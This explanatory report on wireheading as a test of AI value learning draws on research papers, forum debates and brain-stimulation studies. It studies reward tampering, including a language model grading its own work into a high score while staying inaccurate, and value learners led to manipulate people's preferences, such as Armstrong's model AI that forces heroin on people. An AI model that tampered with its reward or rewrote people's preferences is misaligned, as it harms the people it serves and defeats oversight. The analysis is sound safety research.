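# Wireheading as a test of value learning: should an AI follow a person's present preferences or those they would have after the experience?

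## What does the wireheading case ask of an AI?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, typically through an implanted electrode. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s, and the idea comes from experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Philosophers use an idealised version of it to ask what is good for a person, while writers on artificial intelligence ask the narrower question of how an AI that tries to serve a person should decide what that person wants.

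In the wireheading case, an AI can offer Marta, a piano teacher, a safe implant that gives intense pleasure for as long as it runs. She understands the offer and declines it. The AI correctly predicts that if it connected her anyway, she would fight any attempt to switch the implant off and tell anyone who asked that she was glad to have it. The AI's task is to act on what Marta values, but her attitude to the implant now is the opposite of the one she would have afterwards. The AI has to decide which attitude counts, or whether something else does, such as what she would want if she knew what the pleasure was like.

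AI researchers also use "wireheading" for something an AI does to itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering: the AI interferes with the process that produces its reward, the score it is built to maximise, so that the score no longer reflects how well it does the task. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a small instance by letting language models grade their own work and using the grade as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. AISafety.info, an introductory site, distinguishes this from an AI that wireheads humans because its goal is to make them happy. The two can overlap if the AI's reward depends on Marta's approval, since connecting her would tamper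 with the source of that reward. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) lists tampering with a user's preferences as one kind of reward tampering. But even an AI that had no reward to maximise and aimed only to serve Marta would have to choose between her attitudes before and after the experience.

### How an AI learns what someone values

Value learning means designing an AI to learn what people value from evidence, such as their choices, and to act on what it learns. Nate Soares explained the motive in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, but what people manage to specify could match their intentions poorly. Value learning is an attempt to address this by having the machine work out the goal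 from people themselves.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence about a person's preferences: demonstrations, in which the person shows how to do the task; comparisons between two courses of events; ratings on a scale; and stops, in which the person halts the AI. Each gives only partial information. A demonstration covers only the situations that the demonstrator entered. A comparison ranks two alternatives and reveals little about trade-offs beyond them. A rating gives an order without the strength of the preference. A stop marks the AI's behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. Stated wishes are also evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats an instruction such as "Do not go over the water" as a choice among the things the speaker could have said, and maps it to the robot behaviours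 that fit it.

Their framework reads nearly all such evidence in the same way, as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. Let r be a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and here stands for the person's preferences. In the simplest version, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random; with a very large β she almost never errs. The AI starts with some spread of guesses about r and shifts its confidence towards the guesses that made her actual choice likely.

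Suppose the AI thinks it equally probable that the implant is worth 2 units more to Marta than her ordinary life or 2 units less (the numbers are invented). With β = 1, she would refuse the implant with a probability of about 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. After she refuses once, the AI is therefore 88 per cent confident that the implant would be worse for her by her own standards.

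That is a sensible reading of a refusal, but r has no time index. Baur and colleagues treat all the feedback as evidence about one shared reward function, which is reasonable when preferences stay the same while the AI gathers its data. Marta's preferences would change once the current was on, and each kind of evidence about them would reverse.

| Evidence | Before connection | After connection |
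|---|---|---|
| Choice | Declines the implant | Keeps the implant running |
| Stated wish | "Don't connect me" | "Leave it on" |
| Rating | Gives an ordinary day 6 out of 10 | Gives a connected day 10 out of 10 |
| Stop | Halts the AI when it brings the implant | Halts the AI when it comes to remove it |

More choices and ratings would add evidence on both sides without settling which side the AI should follow. The AI needs a rule for that, and these data do not supply one.

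Marta does not yet have the preferences in the right-hand column. She has never had the experience, so the AI must predict how she would respond to it. This is an extreme instance of what de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about much more than their actions can show, and an AI has to infer the rest from a limited sample.

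### The exchange of January 2010

The question entered value learning through LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, where Wei Dai posted *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* on 15 January 2010. Preference utilitarianism is the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Wei Dai observed that an AI with that goal might find it easier to change people's preferences than to change the world. If it counts the preferences of everyone who exists in the future it brings about, it could persuade people to be content, or kill them and create others who are easier to please.

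The obvious fix, counting only the people who exist when the AI decides, would make the AI's goal shift as people are born and die. An AI able to rewrite itself would permanently tie its goal to whoever was alive when it did so. Wei Dai doubted that a utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on those people alone, and asked readers for a better formula. The wireheading case raises much the same difficulty within one life, between the earlier and the later Marta instead of between two generations.

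Ten days later a user called denisbider posted "Welcome to Heaven", which argued that a friendly AI, the forum's term for one that reliably serves human values, should wirehead everyone. The post claimed that enjoyment is what people get from exploring and creating, and that an AI could supply it directly with fewer resources. People who objected would not feel bad for long, because the AI could change their preferences too.

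Wei Dai replied that most utilitarians on the forum cared about satisfying preferences rather than maximising pleasure. He then asked the people who said they did not want wireheading how they knew, having never tried it. A friendly AI might work out what their preferences would be "if you knew what it felt like to be wireheaded", and it might conclude that they would favour it. He explained the next day that people without this knowledge should perhaps be less sure of their refusal. He was not proposing to wirehead anyone by force.

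Kaj Sotala, another contributor, replied on 26 January in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (Sotala, 2010), but at first he misread the argument. He reported Wei Dai as saying that our wireheaded selves would probably prefer to be wireheaded, so we might be wrong about what we want now. His strong reply to that version was a case he called anti-wireheading, in which a man is rewired to feel excruciating pain and also to compulsively seek to stay in that state. The man would cling to the pain just as Marta would cling to the pleasure, yet hardly anyone would conclude that he had been mistaken to refuse the rewiring.

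Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that the post had misstated his argument, and he asked for a correction. Sotala added a bracketed note near the top explaining that Dai had argued an AI might tell us we would prefer wireheading if we knew what it felt like, and that his claim was not about what our wireheaded selves would say.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai listed the ways in which a want can change. He thought a change was acceptable if it came from new evidence, from working out the consequences of existing beliefs, or from correcting an earlier error of reasoning. He thought it was unacceptable if it came from a new error or brain damage. For forgetting and deliberate physical alteration, his answer was "it depends". Learning what an experience feels like is new evidence, but he suggested that an AI predicting what someone would want after a device has rewired them is doing something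 closer to extrapolating brain damage.

Anti-wireheading shows that what a person would choose if they knew how an experience felt can differ from what they would want after having it. The man in the example would obviously not choose it if he knew what it felt like, but he would want to keep it afterwards, because the example stipulates this. Sotala's reply therefore defeats an appeal to what people want afterwards, but not Wei Dai's argument, which concerns what they would choose if they knew how the experience felt. Whether that argument shows any error in a person who refuses is a separate dispute.

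### Three preferences in one person

An AI that has to choose for Marta thus has three candidates to choose from.

Marta's present preferences are what she wants now, before any stimulation, and can include what she wants for the distant future. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard gives the example of becoming a methamphetamine addict. Addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he considers this a bad result because he cares about both today. An AI that follows Marta's present preferences can take full account of what she will later feel and want, but it judges all of it by what matters to her now.

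Her post-experience preferences are what she would want after actually undergoing the stimulation, with whatever changes it makes to her brain.

Her informed preferences are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, including what the experience is like, and were otherwise unchanged. Wei Dai illustrated this with a choice between two ice creams of unknown taste. You pick the red one because you like red, and an AI predicts that you would pick the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Sotala agreed that he would switch, since the information helps him get the good ice cream he already wanted. He would not switch if he wanted the best ice cream that was not blue.

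When the only options are connecting and not connecting, at least two of the three candidates must agree. With a third option, all three can disagree. A commenter on Wei Dai's first post had proposed timed wireheading, a year on and a year off. Suppose the AI offers Marta a shorter version, one hour every Sunday, with an automatic cut-off that leaves her as she was. At present she wants none of it, partly because she imagines a drugged stupor and partly because she wants to go on teaching. If she learned, without the implant altering her, that the pleasure is clear-headed, she would no longer fear the stupor but would still want to teach, so she would accept the Sunday hour but not a permanent connection. After a permanent connection, she would want the permanent connection.

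The answers depend on why Marta refuses and on what the implant does. If she refuses because she wants to be someone who does things, not because of how the implant feels, then knowing the feeling changes nothing and her informed preference is also "never". Sotala noted that the brain has separate systems for feeling pleasure and for seeking it, so a device could give her great pleasure and still leave her indifferent to whether it continued. The usual case assumes a device that makes her want to keep using it, so her post-experience preference depends on the device as much as on her.

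### What the case holds fixed

Three assumptions keep other considerations out of the test. The first is that connecting Marta harms nobody else. Several people in the 2010 thread gave social reasons for refusing: friends would miss them, and they would use up resources and contribute nothing. If Marta had a small child, the AI could decline for the child's sake without considering what Marta herself wants.

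The second is that the implant does no damage to her health. Niven's wireheads die of self-neglect. If Marta would starve, her wish to stay alive would explain her refusal, and knowing more about the pleasure probably wouldn't change it.

The third assumption, that the AI predicts accurately, is the most demanding. It rules out the easy answer that the AI should leave Marta alone because it might be wrong about how she would react. It also covers two predictions. Connecting her and watching would test the prediction that she would cling, but not the prediction of what she would want if she knew the feeling and were otherwise unchanged, since connecting her might change her in other ways.

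The wireheading case is artificial, and commenters under Wei Dai's first post disagreed about whether artificial thought experiments in general are useful. One held that their artificiality isolates the relevant intuitions from noise. Another answered that our intuitions may no longer guide us in a world strange enough to meet the experiment's conditions. This objection has some force against using a gut reaction to the implant to find the right answer, but less against using the case to compare rules for an AI. A general rule yields some action even in strange situations, and its designers would want to know what that action is.

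The assumptions don't specify whether the implant can be removed, and some conclusions depend on this. If removal restores Marta's former wants, the harm from a wrongful connection is temporary, and the AI could run a timed trial, after which she could judge the experience with memories of both conditions. If the implant can't be removed, or the craving persists after removal, the harm is permanent. After a wrongful refusal, Marta misses only the pleasure she would have had in the meantime, since the AI can offer again tomorrow. An AI that is unsure which of the three preferences it ought to follow therefore has a reason to wait, even if it predicts all three perfectly.

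A trial works only if the cut-off is automatic or the AI is prepared to override Marta's protests when the time comes, because once connected she will not let anyone use an off switch. In the 2010 thread, Sotala described a mind that wants the stimulation for as long as it lasts and stops wanting it the moment it ends. In Marta's case, an AI that always follows her current wishes would not connect her on Monday, but if someone else connected her overnight, it would not disconnect her on Tuesday.

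The objection from anti-wireheading applies whether or not the device can be removed. The man who clings to his pain would do so either way, so Marta's predicted clinging is not, by itself, a reason to connect her in either case.

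## How can learning from behaviour lead an AI to favour wireheading?

An AI that learns from a person's behaviour updates its confidence in different candidate utility functions, which play the same role here as reward functions. To predict what she would do if a given candidate were true, it also needs a human model, which is an assumption about how her wants produce her actions.

Marta's refusal and her later clinging contradict each other only if every candidate gives the implant a single value. The AI may also consider candidates on which the implant's value to her changes once she is connected. Such a candidate can predict both the refusal and the clinging perfectly. Stuart Armstrong's post *Heroin model* shows what can follow. Its AI treats a person's preferences as a fixed fact that it cannot influence. At first it leaves the person alone, but after learning more about people, it forces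 a drug on them.

### The heroin model

The AI can either force heroin on the person (F) or not (¬F). The person then responds in one of five ways: strongly seeking out heroin (a++), seeking it (a+), being indifferent to it (a0), avoiding it (a−) or strongly avoiding it (a−−). These responses bring the person almost no utility and matter only as evidence. A person desperately seeks more heroin if forced to take it (F → a++) and moderately avoids it otherwise (¬F → a−).

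The candidate utility functions use the same marks. U(++) belongs to someone who strongly prefers heroin, U(−) to someone who mildly prefers to avoid it, and so on. There are also compound candidates, such as U(++,−), which belongs to someone who strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it if the AI does not. Pairing each of the five attitudes in the first case with each of the five in the second gives 25 candidates, including the five simple ones. U(++) gives F a score of 2 and ¬F a score of −2. U(++,−) gives F a score of 2 and ¬F a score of 1, because avoiding heroin when the AI does not force it satisfies the person's mild preference.

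Armstrong uses the simplest human model, μ, in which the person is rational. Someone with U(−) therefore always does a−, and someone with U(++,−) does a++ after an injection and a− without one.

The AI begins with a sensible prior that puts probability 0.45 on U(−), 0.45 on U(−−) and the remaining 0.10 on everything else. However it spreads that remainder, forcing heroin (F) has an expected utility of at most −1.15 and refraining (¬F) has one of at least 1.15, so the AI refrains. It then learns all about how humans behave, including both F → a++ and ¬F → a−. Only U(++,−) predicts both facts, so all the probability moves to it. The expected utility is now 2 for F and 1 for ¬F, so the AI injects the heroin.

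The switch happens in one step because this human model allows for no mistakes, but a model that allows for them only slows the switch down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gives U(++,−) a prior of only 0.001 and divides 0.099 equally among the other 22 candidates. People take the action their utility function implies 96 per cent of the time, and each of the other four actions 1 per cent of the time. The AI assumes that everyone has the same utility function. It reads case records in pairs, one of somebody who craved heroin after an injection and one of somebody who had no injection and avoided the drug.

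| | Prior | After one pair of records | After two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of U(−−) | 0.45 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| Probability of U(−) | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Probability of U(++,−) | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of F | −1.34 | −0.41 | 1.86 |
| Expected utility of ¬F | 1.33 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The AI starts with odds of 450 to 1 against the compound candidate, U(++,−), relative to U(−). Each pair of case records multiplies the odds in favour of U(++,−) by 96, so four records are enough to make the AI inject.

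### What went wrong

The AI's mistake is in μ. Its arithmetic and its predictions of behaviour are correct, but it treats the craving as a rational person's expression of a utility function they had all along. The injection actually replaced what the person wanted.

Armstrong writes the corrected human model as μ′. Under μ′, an injected person seeks heroin whatever their utility function was:

P′(a++ | F, U) = 1 for every U.

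Every candidate now predicts the craving equally well, so seeing it favours none of them. The records of people who had no injection still provide evidence. After the same two pairs of records, an AI using μ′ would be about 97 per cent confident in U(−), would expect −0.97 from forcing heroin and 1.00 from refraining, and would leave the person alone. It would still regard U(++,−) as 450 times less likely than U(−), as at the start, and no number of observed cravings could change that ratio. Its decision to refrain therefore depends on the prior, and if its designers had chosen one that favoured U(++,−), the corrected human model would not have stopped it from forcing heroin.

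The AI cannot move from μ to μ′ by observing people, because any behaviour is rational under some sufficiently complicated utility function. Better prediction makes the AI behave worse in this example, since it was safe only while it didn't know about craving. The AI would not regard itself as manipulating anyone, because it would believe it had discovered what people already wanted and was acting on it. Only someone who accepts μ′ would describe it as changing people's preferences to suit itself.

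If F stands for connecting Marta to the implant, an AI with μ can reach the same conclusion without ever having connected anyone. It only needs to predict, correctly, that she would cling. (An AI with the right human model could still harm her if its objective rewarded changing her preferences, but that would be a fault in the objective and not in the inference.)

### Does craving show a gain or a loss?

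A reader objected in the comments under *Heroin model* that the person's behaviour does not imply that the AI will inject. The candidate U(++,−) joins two scales, one for life after an injection and one for life without it, and the person's acts reveal nothing about how the scales line up. The choice rule common in value learning, in which the probability of an option c rises with exp(β · r(c)), shows why. If we subtract a constant k from the reward of everything the person can do after an injection, the new probability is

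exp(β(r(c) − k)) / Σ exp(β(r(c′) − k)) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

because the factor exp(−βk) appears in every term and cancels. The reader took k = 1000. An AI that adopted this shifted candidate would predict exactly the same craving, but it would score F at −998 and never inject. Which version it learns depends on its prior.

The reader also asked why frantic seeking should show that the drug brings a high reward, when it could equally show that going without the drug has become terrible. Armstrong answered that he had first framed the model in terms of reward signals, where the AI estimates the size of a reward from the behaviour that follows it. On that assumption, if a person seeks the drug strongly after F, the AI takes this as evidence that life after F is better. He agreed that utility functions need a common scale to be compared, and he called the question about loss a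 good point. But he still thought a person would be easier to satisfy if a single desire for heroin replaced their difficult wishes about art and meaning. The reader replied that an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply.

I think the objection succeeds against any claim that such an AI must inject.

 It gives little reassurance, though, because the behaviour does not rule out the dangerous scale either.

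In Armstrong's model of the heroin case, the person never chooses between F and ¬F, but here the AI offers Marta the implant and she declines. Her refusal is evidence about how the two scales compare, since a rational woman who scored connection at 2 and ordinary life at 1 would have accepted. A different fixed utility function fits everything she does: 1 for never connecting, 0 for staying connected and −5 for losing the implant once she has it (these numbers are also invented). She refuses the implant because 1 is more than 0, and clings to it once connected because 0 is more than −5. An AI that settled on this function would not connect her, and would not disconnect her if somebody else had.

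This is the reader's "loss" interpretation, and it doesn't require any irrationality. Here too, the AI's conclusion depends on its model of humans. It returns to the heroin result only if it discounts her refusal, for instance because the model assumes that people are poor judges of what they have never tried.

### Why more data does not supply the human model

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of the problem. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes that the AI knows π perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing. The AI still has to separate what she wants (R) from how well she pursues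 it (p).

Their first theorem is that every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because there is always a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that Marta wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational from moment to moment and wants only to do whatever she does, which means refusing the implant before she is connected and clinging to it afterwards. A third is that she is perfectly anti-rational and detests everything she does. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a twin (−p, −R) of nearly the same length,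 in which she wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. An AI that relies on simplicity therefore can't even determine whether she likes the implant or hates it.

The parts of this argument differ in strength. The theorem about planners is certain and almost trivial. The results about simplicity hold for any "reasonable" programming language, but "reasonable" has no generally accepted definition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and support this by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

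An appendix to the paper considers an AI that can either leave a person alone or wirehead them, overriding them so that they perfectly pursue a new reward function. One explanation of the person's behaviour in both cases (μ) is that they are rational throughout and always had a "twisted" reward function, which matches the old one before the override and the new one after it. Another (μ′) is that their reward function never changed and the override took away their ability to act on it. Both explanations fit all possible behaviour.

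The AI can favour wireheading even if it thinks the twisted function is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives that function a probability of 0.01, and that Marta's ordinary life scores 0.6 by her present preferences. If connected life scores 1 by the twisted function and 0.1 by her present preferences, connecting her has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11, and the AI refrains. If a gentler device left her teaching almost as before, and that life scored 0.599 by her present preferences, the expected value would be about 0.603 and the AI would connect her. So when the probability is low, the AI avoids changes that she would now mind a good deal, but may still make ones that she would mind only slightly.

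The AI lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that observation alone cannot provide. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Designers could therefore build in the assumption that a forced injection overrides a person's preferences. Less blatant influences are harder to classify. The paper contrasts informative advertisements with manipulative ones, and listing every manipulative influence in advance would take a designer a long time.

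Asking people whether addicts really want heroin does not get around the theorem, because their answers are also behaviour, and the AI needs a model of humans to interpret them. Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game either because she wants the money and has worked out the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and thinks from his manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produced it would show which she wanted, if we could tell what its parts represented.

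Not every inaccuracy in a human model leads to disaster, either. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that any usable model of human behaviour will be wrong somewhere, and derive exact conditions for how far people may depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes faulty. The heroin case is awkward because the AI's mistaken model fits the data perfectly, so the AI would see no departure.

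### Judging an action by the utility function that comes later

A second route to wireheading runs through the way a learning AI compares its options. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that holds a pool of possible utility functions, weighted by probability, and updates the weights as it interacts with the world. It judges each possible future by the weights it would have in that future. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a closely related rule. Slightly simplified, the agent picks the action a that maximises

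Σ P(w | a) · Σ P(u | w) · u(w),

where the outer sum runs over possible futures w, the inner sum runs over utility functions u, and P(u | w) is the agent's confidence in u if w comes about.

An agent that judges by its present weights would have no reason to learn what you want, which is a good reason to use later weights. The post *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work and does not know where you are. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1, then by the drone's present weights, split evenly between home and work, delivering to either place is worth 0.5, and finding out first would reduce that to 0.4. By the weights it would have after finding out, finding out and then delivering is worth 0.9.

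The same feature becomes dangerous when the agent can influence the answer. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child already knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, and that it is easier to succeed as a banker, with a reward of 10 against 1. The child therefore asks the mother, to be given the easier goal. Similarly, an AI that already knows Marta would say no today and yes once connected can determine her answer by choosing when to ask. It has an incentive to ask after she is connected, because she would then be easier to please.

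*Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick check for this fault, which is whether the AI would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. The post applies the check to an AI that learns from people's corrections and whose only job is to flag every 9 in a collection of handwritten digits. If the AI scores its actions by the standards people will later have taught it, it would gain by using the button to make people easy to satisfy, even though its task is harmless. The implant in Marta's case plays the same role as the button.

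As the post acknowledges, the agent in Dewey's formal scheme cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function if the probabilities are well behaved. The problem arises when designers let the agent update on feedback from people it can alter. As a remedy, the post proposes that the AI predict future feedback with a model that leaves out its own influence on that feedback. Such an AI would expect Marta to go on refusing even after it had connected her, so it would see nothing to gain by connecting her. Its prediction would be false, and the post admits that this is an odd sort of doublethink. The model would also leave out harmless influences, such as telling Marta a fact that changes her mind.

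### Everitt and Hutter's constraint

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent's actions instead. They use "wireheading" to mean what this report calls reward tampering. Their framework treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, but they expect it to extend to evidence from a person's actions. The approach builds on a principle that Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics. An agent may learn that one utility function is more likely than it thought, but it must not be able to predict which way its own action will shift its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter give the example that seeing milk in the fridge should convince you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not.

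The agent in their paper keeps two sets of probabilities. B(r | s) is how likely it thinks it is to observe reward r in state s, whatever the cause. C(r | s) is how likely r would be if the reward honestly reflected the true utility function, given the agent's current beliefs. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that the action might bring about. It follows that

C(u) = Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r),

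where the sum runs over the possible rewards. The left side is the agent's present confidence in u, and the right side is the confidence it expects to have afterwards.

Their numerical example involves a chess-playing agent, but it transfers easily to Marta. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which connection scores −1, and 1/3 to one on which it scores 1, while ordinary life scores 0 on both. The AI knows that Marta, once connected, would rate the experience at 1. Without the constraint, it treats that rating as proof that the favourable function is correct, so it values connecting her at 1. The constraint rules the action out, because B gives the top rating a probability of 1 while C gives it only 1/3. Judged by the AI's present beliefs, connecting her is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 for leaving her alone.

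Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, in some of which the agent's reward sensor was corrupted. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with uncorrupted sensors.

The constraint removes the incentive to manufacture favourable evidence while still letting the agent learn. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists, and that B and C agree whenever the evidence has not been manipulated. To satisfy this last assumption, an AI that learns from Marta's behaviour must already have a human model, meaning knowledge of how she would behave under each utility function if nothing had interfered with her.

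In the heroin model, once the AI has read enough case records to become convinced of U(++,−), it expects craving after an injection, and its beliefs about utility also imply craving. B and C therefore agree, so the constraint permits the injection, which scores 2 against 1. The AI misread evidence from other people's injections rather than steering its own beliefs, and a constraint on its own actions does not prevent that mistake.

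Keeping expected beliefs constant can also fail to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and normally its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal and want its own side to lose. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting white to win, so its expected goal stays the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal. They therefore ask for a stronger property called uninfluenceability, which requires the correct reward function to depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. What Marta wanted before the AI did anything would be such a fact, unlike what she says after connection.

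### Recent models of people who change

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study people whose behaviour shifts while an AI learns from it, and most assume that the person's underlying preferences stay fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, an observer can do nearly as well by copying their latest choice, but cannot in general recover how strongly they prefer one thing to another. The observer can recover those strengths under the stronger assumption that the person's own estimates converge on the truth and their choices follow those estimates with a known form of noise.

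Both results rely on later behaviour being better evidence of what a person wants than earlier behaviour. That is reasonable for films, but in Marta's case it would lead the AI to treat her clinging as a sign that she had discovered what she wanted all along. The observer in these models also only watches, whereas an AI that can offer an implant can cause the later behaviour.

In an economic model from *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a provider chooses which goods a consumer gets to experience, and she learns her own tastes from how much she enjoys them. The provider can arrange the sequence to help her discover her tastes or to mislead her about them, and offering one good at a time teaches her the most. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots steer people into situations where their actions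 reveal their goals. Such influence can improve the evidence about a person's goal because the goal stays the same throughout, an assumption that fails if an implant rewrites the goal.

Researchers can also try to change how people answer, instead of changing the AI's model of them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports randomised experiments in which some participants received training or a reworded question meant to make their answers fit the model that the learning algorithm assumes. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The experimenters could check the answers because they had taught participants the correct reward function beforehand. Nobody could check Marta's answers this way, because the dispute is about which reward function is correct.

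*Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change but limits how far an AI may move them. It compares how the preferences would develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, then caps both the largest single shift and the total shift over time. Almost any cap would rule out connecting Marta, whose attitude to the implant would reverse at once. But a cap on the size of a shift applies equally to a sudden change of mind that she would welcome, such as one that came from learning a new fact. Somebody must also choose the baseline, and according to the paper, the appropriate one depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

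## Does wanting more stimulation show that the person enjoys it?

Marta would fight to keep the implant, but this does not show that she enjoyed it. The experiments that gave rise to the idea of wireheading mostly measured how hard animals and people would work for stimulation. Fewer recorded how it felt, and the two measures do not always match.

### Rats that press for current

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds was pressing a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a free-roaming rat when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last received one. Olds and Milner then let rats stimulate themselves with a lever, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954). The septal area lies in the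 middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts that rats pressed for current there about as readily as animals work for natural rewards, and that the two researchers inferred the current was somehow rewarding.

In one early apparatus, a rat stepped on a pedal 200 times or more in the first hour when the pedal delivered current. A rat whose pedal delivered nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal stood by the only opening. After that, it did so about five times an hour or less.

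In later experiments, rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus pressed a lever for stimulation several thousand times an hour for days. They crossed electrified grids to reach the lever and tolerated stronger shocks for stimulation than for food. In a 48-hour test, rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed sharply after four to eight hours. When experimenters offered food and stimulation together for a limited time each day, rats gave up food to the point of starvation. This result does not show whether rats would do the same if food were always available.

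All this shows that the current strongly motivated behavior, but not that it was pleasant. Animals that work to switch stimulation on will often also work to switch it off, which would be odd if it felt good the whole time.

### What the patients felt

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, tried the same thing on people. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment by his group on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The man had a lever and a button, and the researchers varied which electrode each one activated. They labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive", but these terms came from animal research and don't describe a feeling.

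Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and when the researchers took the stimulator away, he pleaded to use it a few more times. His case is evidence of real pleasure, though "alertness" and "warmth" are much milder than the ecstasy in wirehead fiction.

Other patients' reports vary widely. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* says that people with schizophrenia felt alert and well when Heath and a colleague stimulated their septal area, and a few had immediate relief from pain. Another doctor, Gol, stimulated the same region in six patients with severe pain, but only one had satisfactory relief. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* adds that the others still found the stimulation comfortable. In a later series, a weak current eased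 pain and a stronger one produced well-being and relaxation, but another researcher reported flushing, tingling and nausea.

The closest case to wireheading in the medical literature is a 48-year-old woman described by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986) in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*. To treat her chronic pain, she had an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which relays sensory signals. She discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations and began turning up the current. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make it stronger. During stimulation, the left side of her body weakened and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities declined. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded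 the device back.

The passages of the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describe the woman's "pleasurable response" with strong sexual arousal but no orgasm. *The Erotic Button*, a newsletter article, wrongly argues that she could not have felt any pleasure. The same article reports that she called the experience "pleasant discomfort", so she did not deny feeling pleasure, though her description was lukewarm. (The article also puts the electrode on the left, although stimulation on the right would be expected to cause weakness on the left of the body.)

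In an email quoted in the article, Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, says he thinks nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description. He sees "a massive explanatory gap" between the modest experience and her intense desire to continue it. One patient, who was also in chronic pain, can't show how much of that desire came from pleasure. But her case does show that someone can seek stimulation desperately without describing it as wonderful.

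### Wanting and liking

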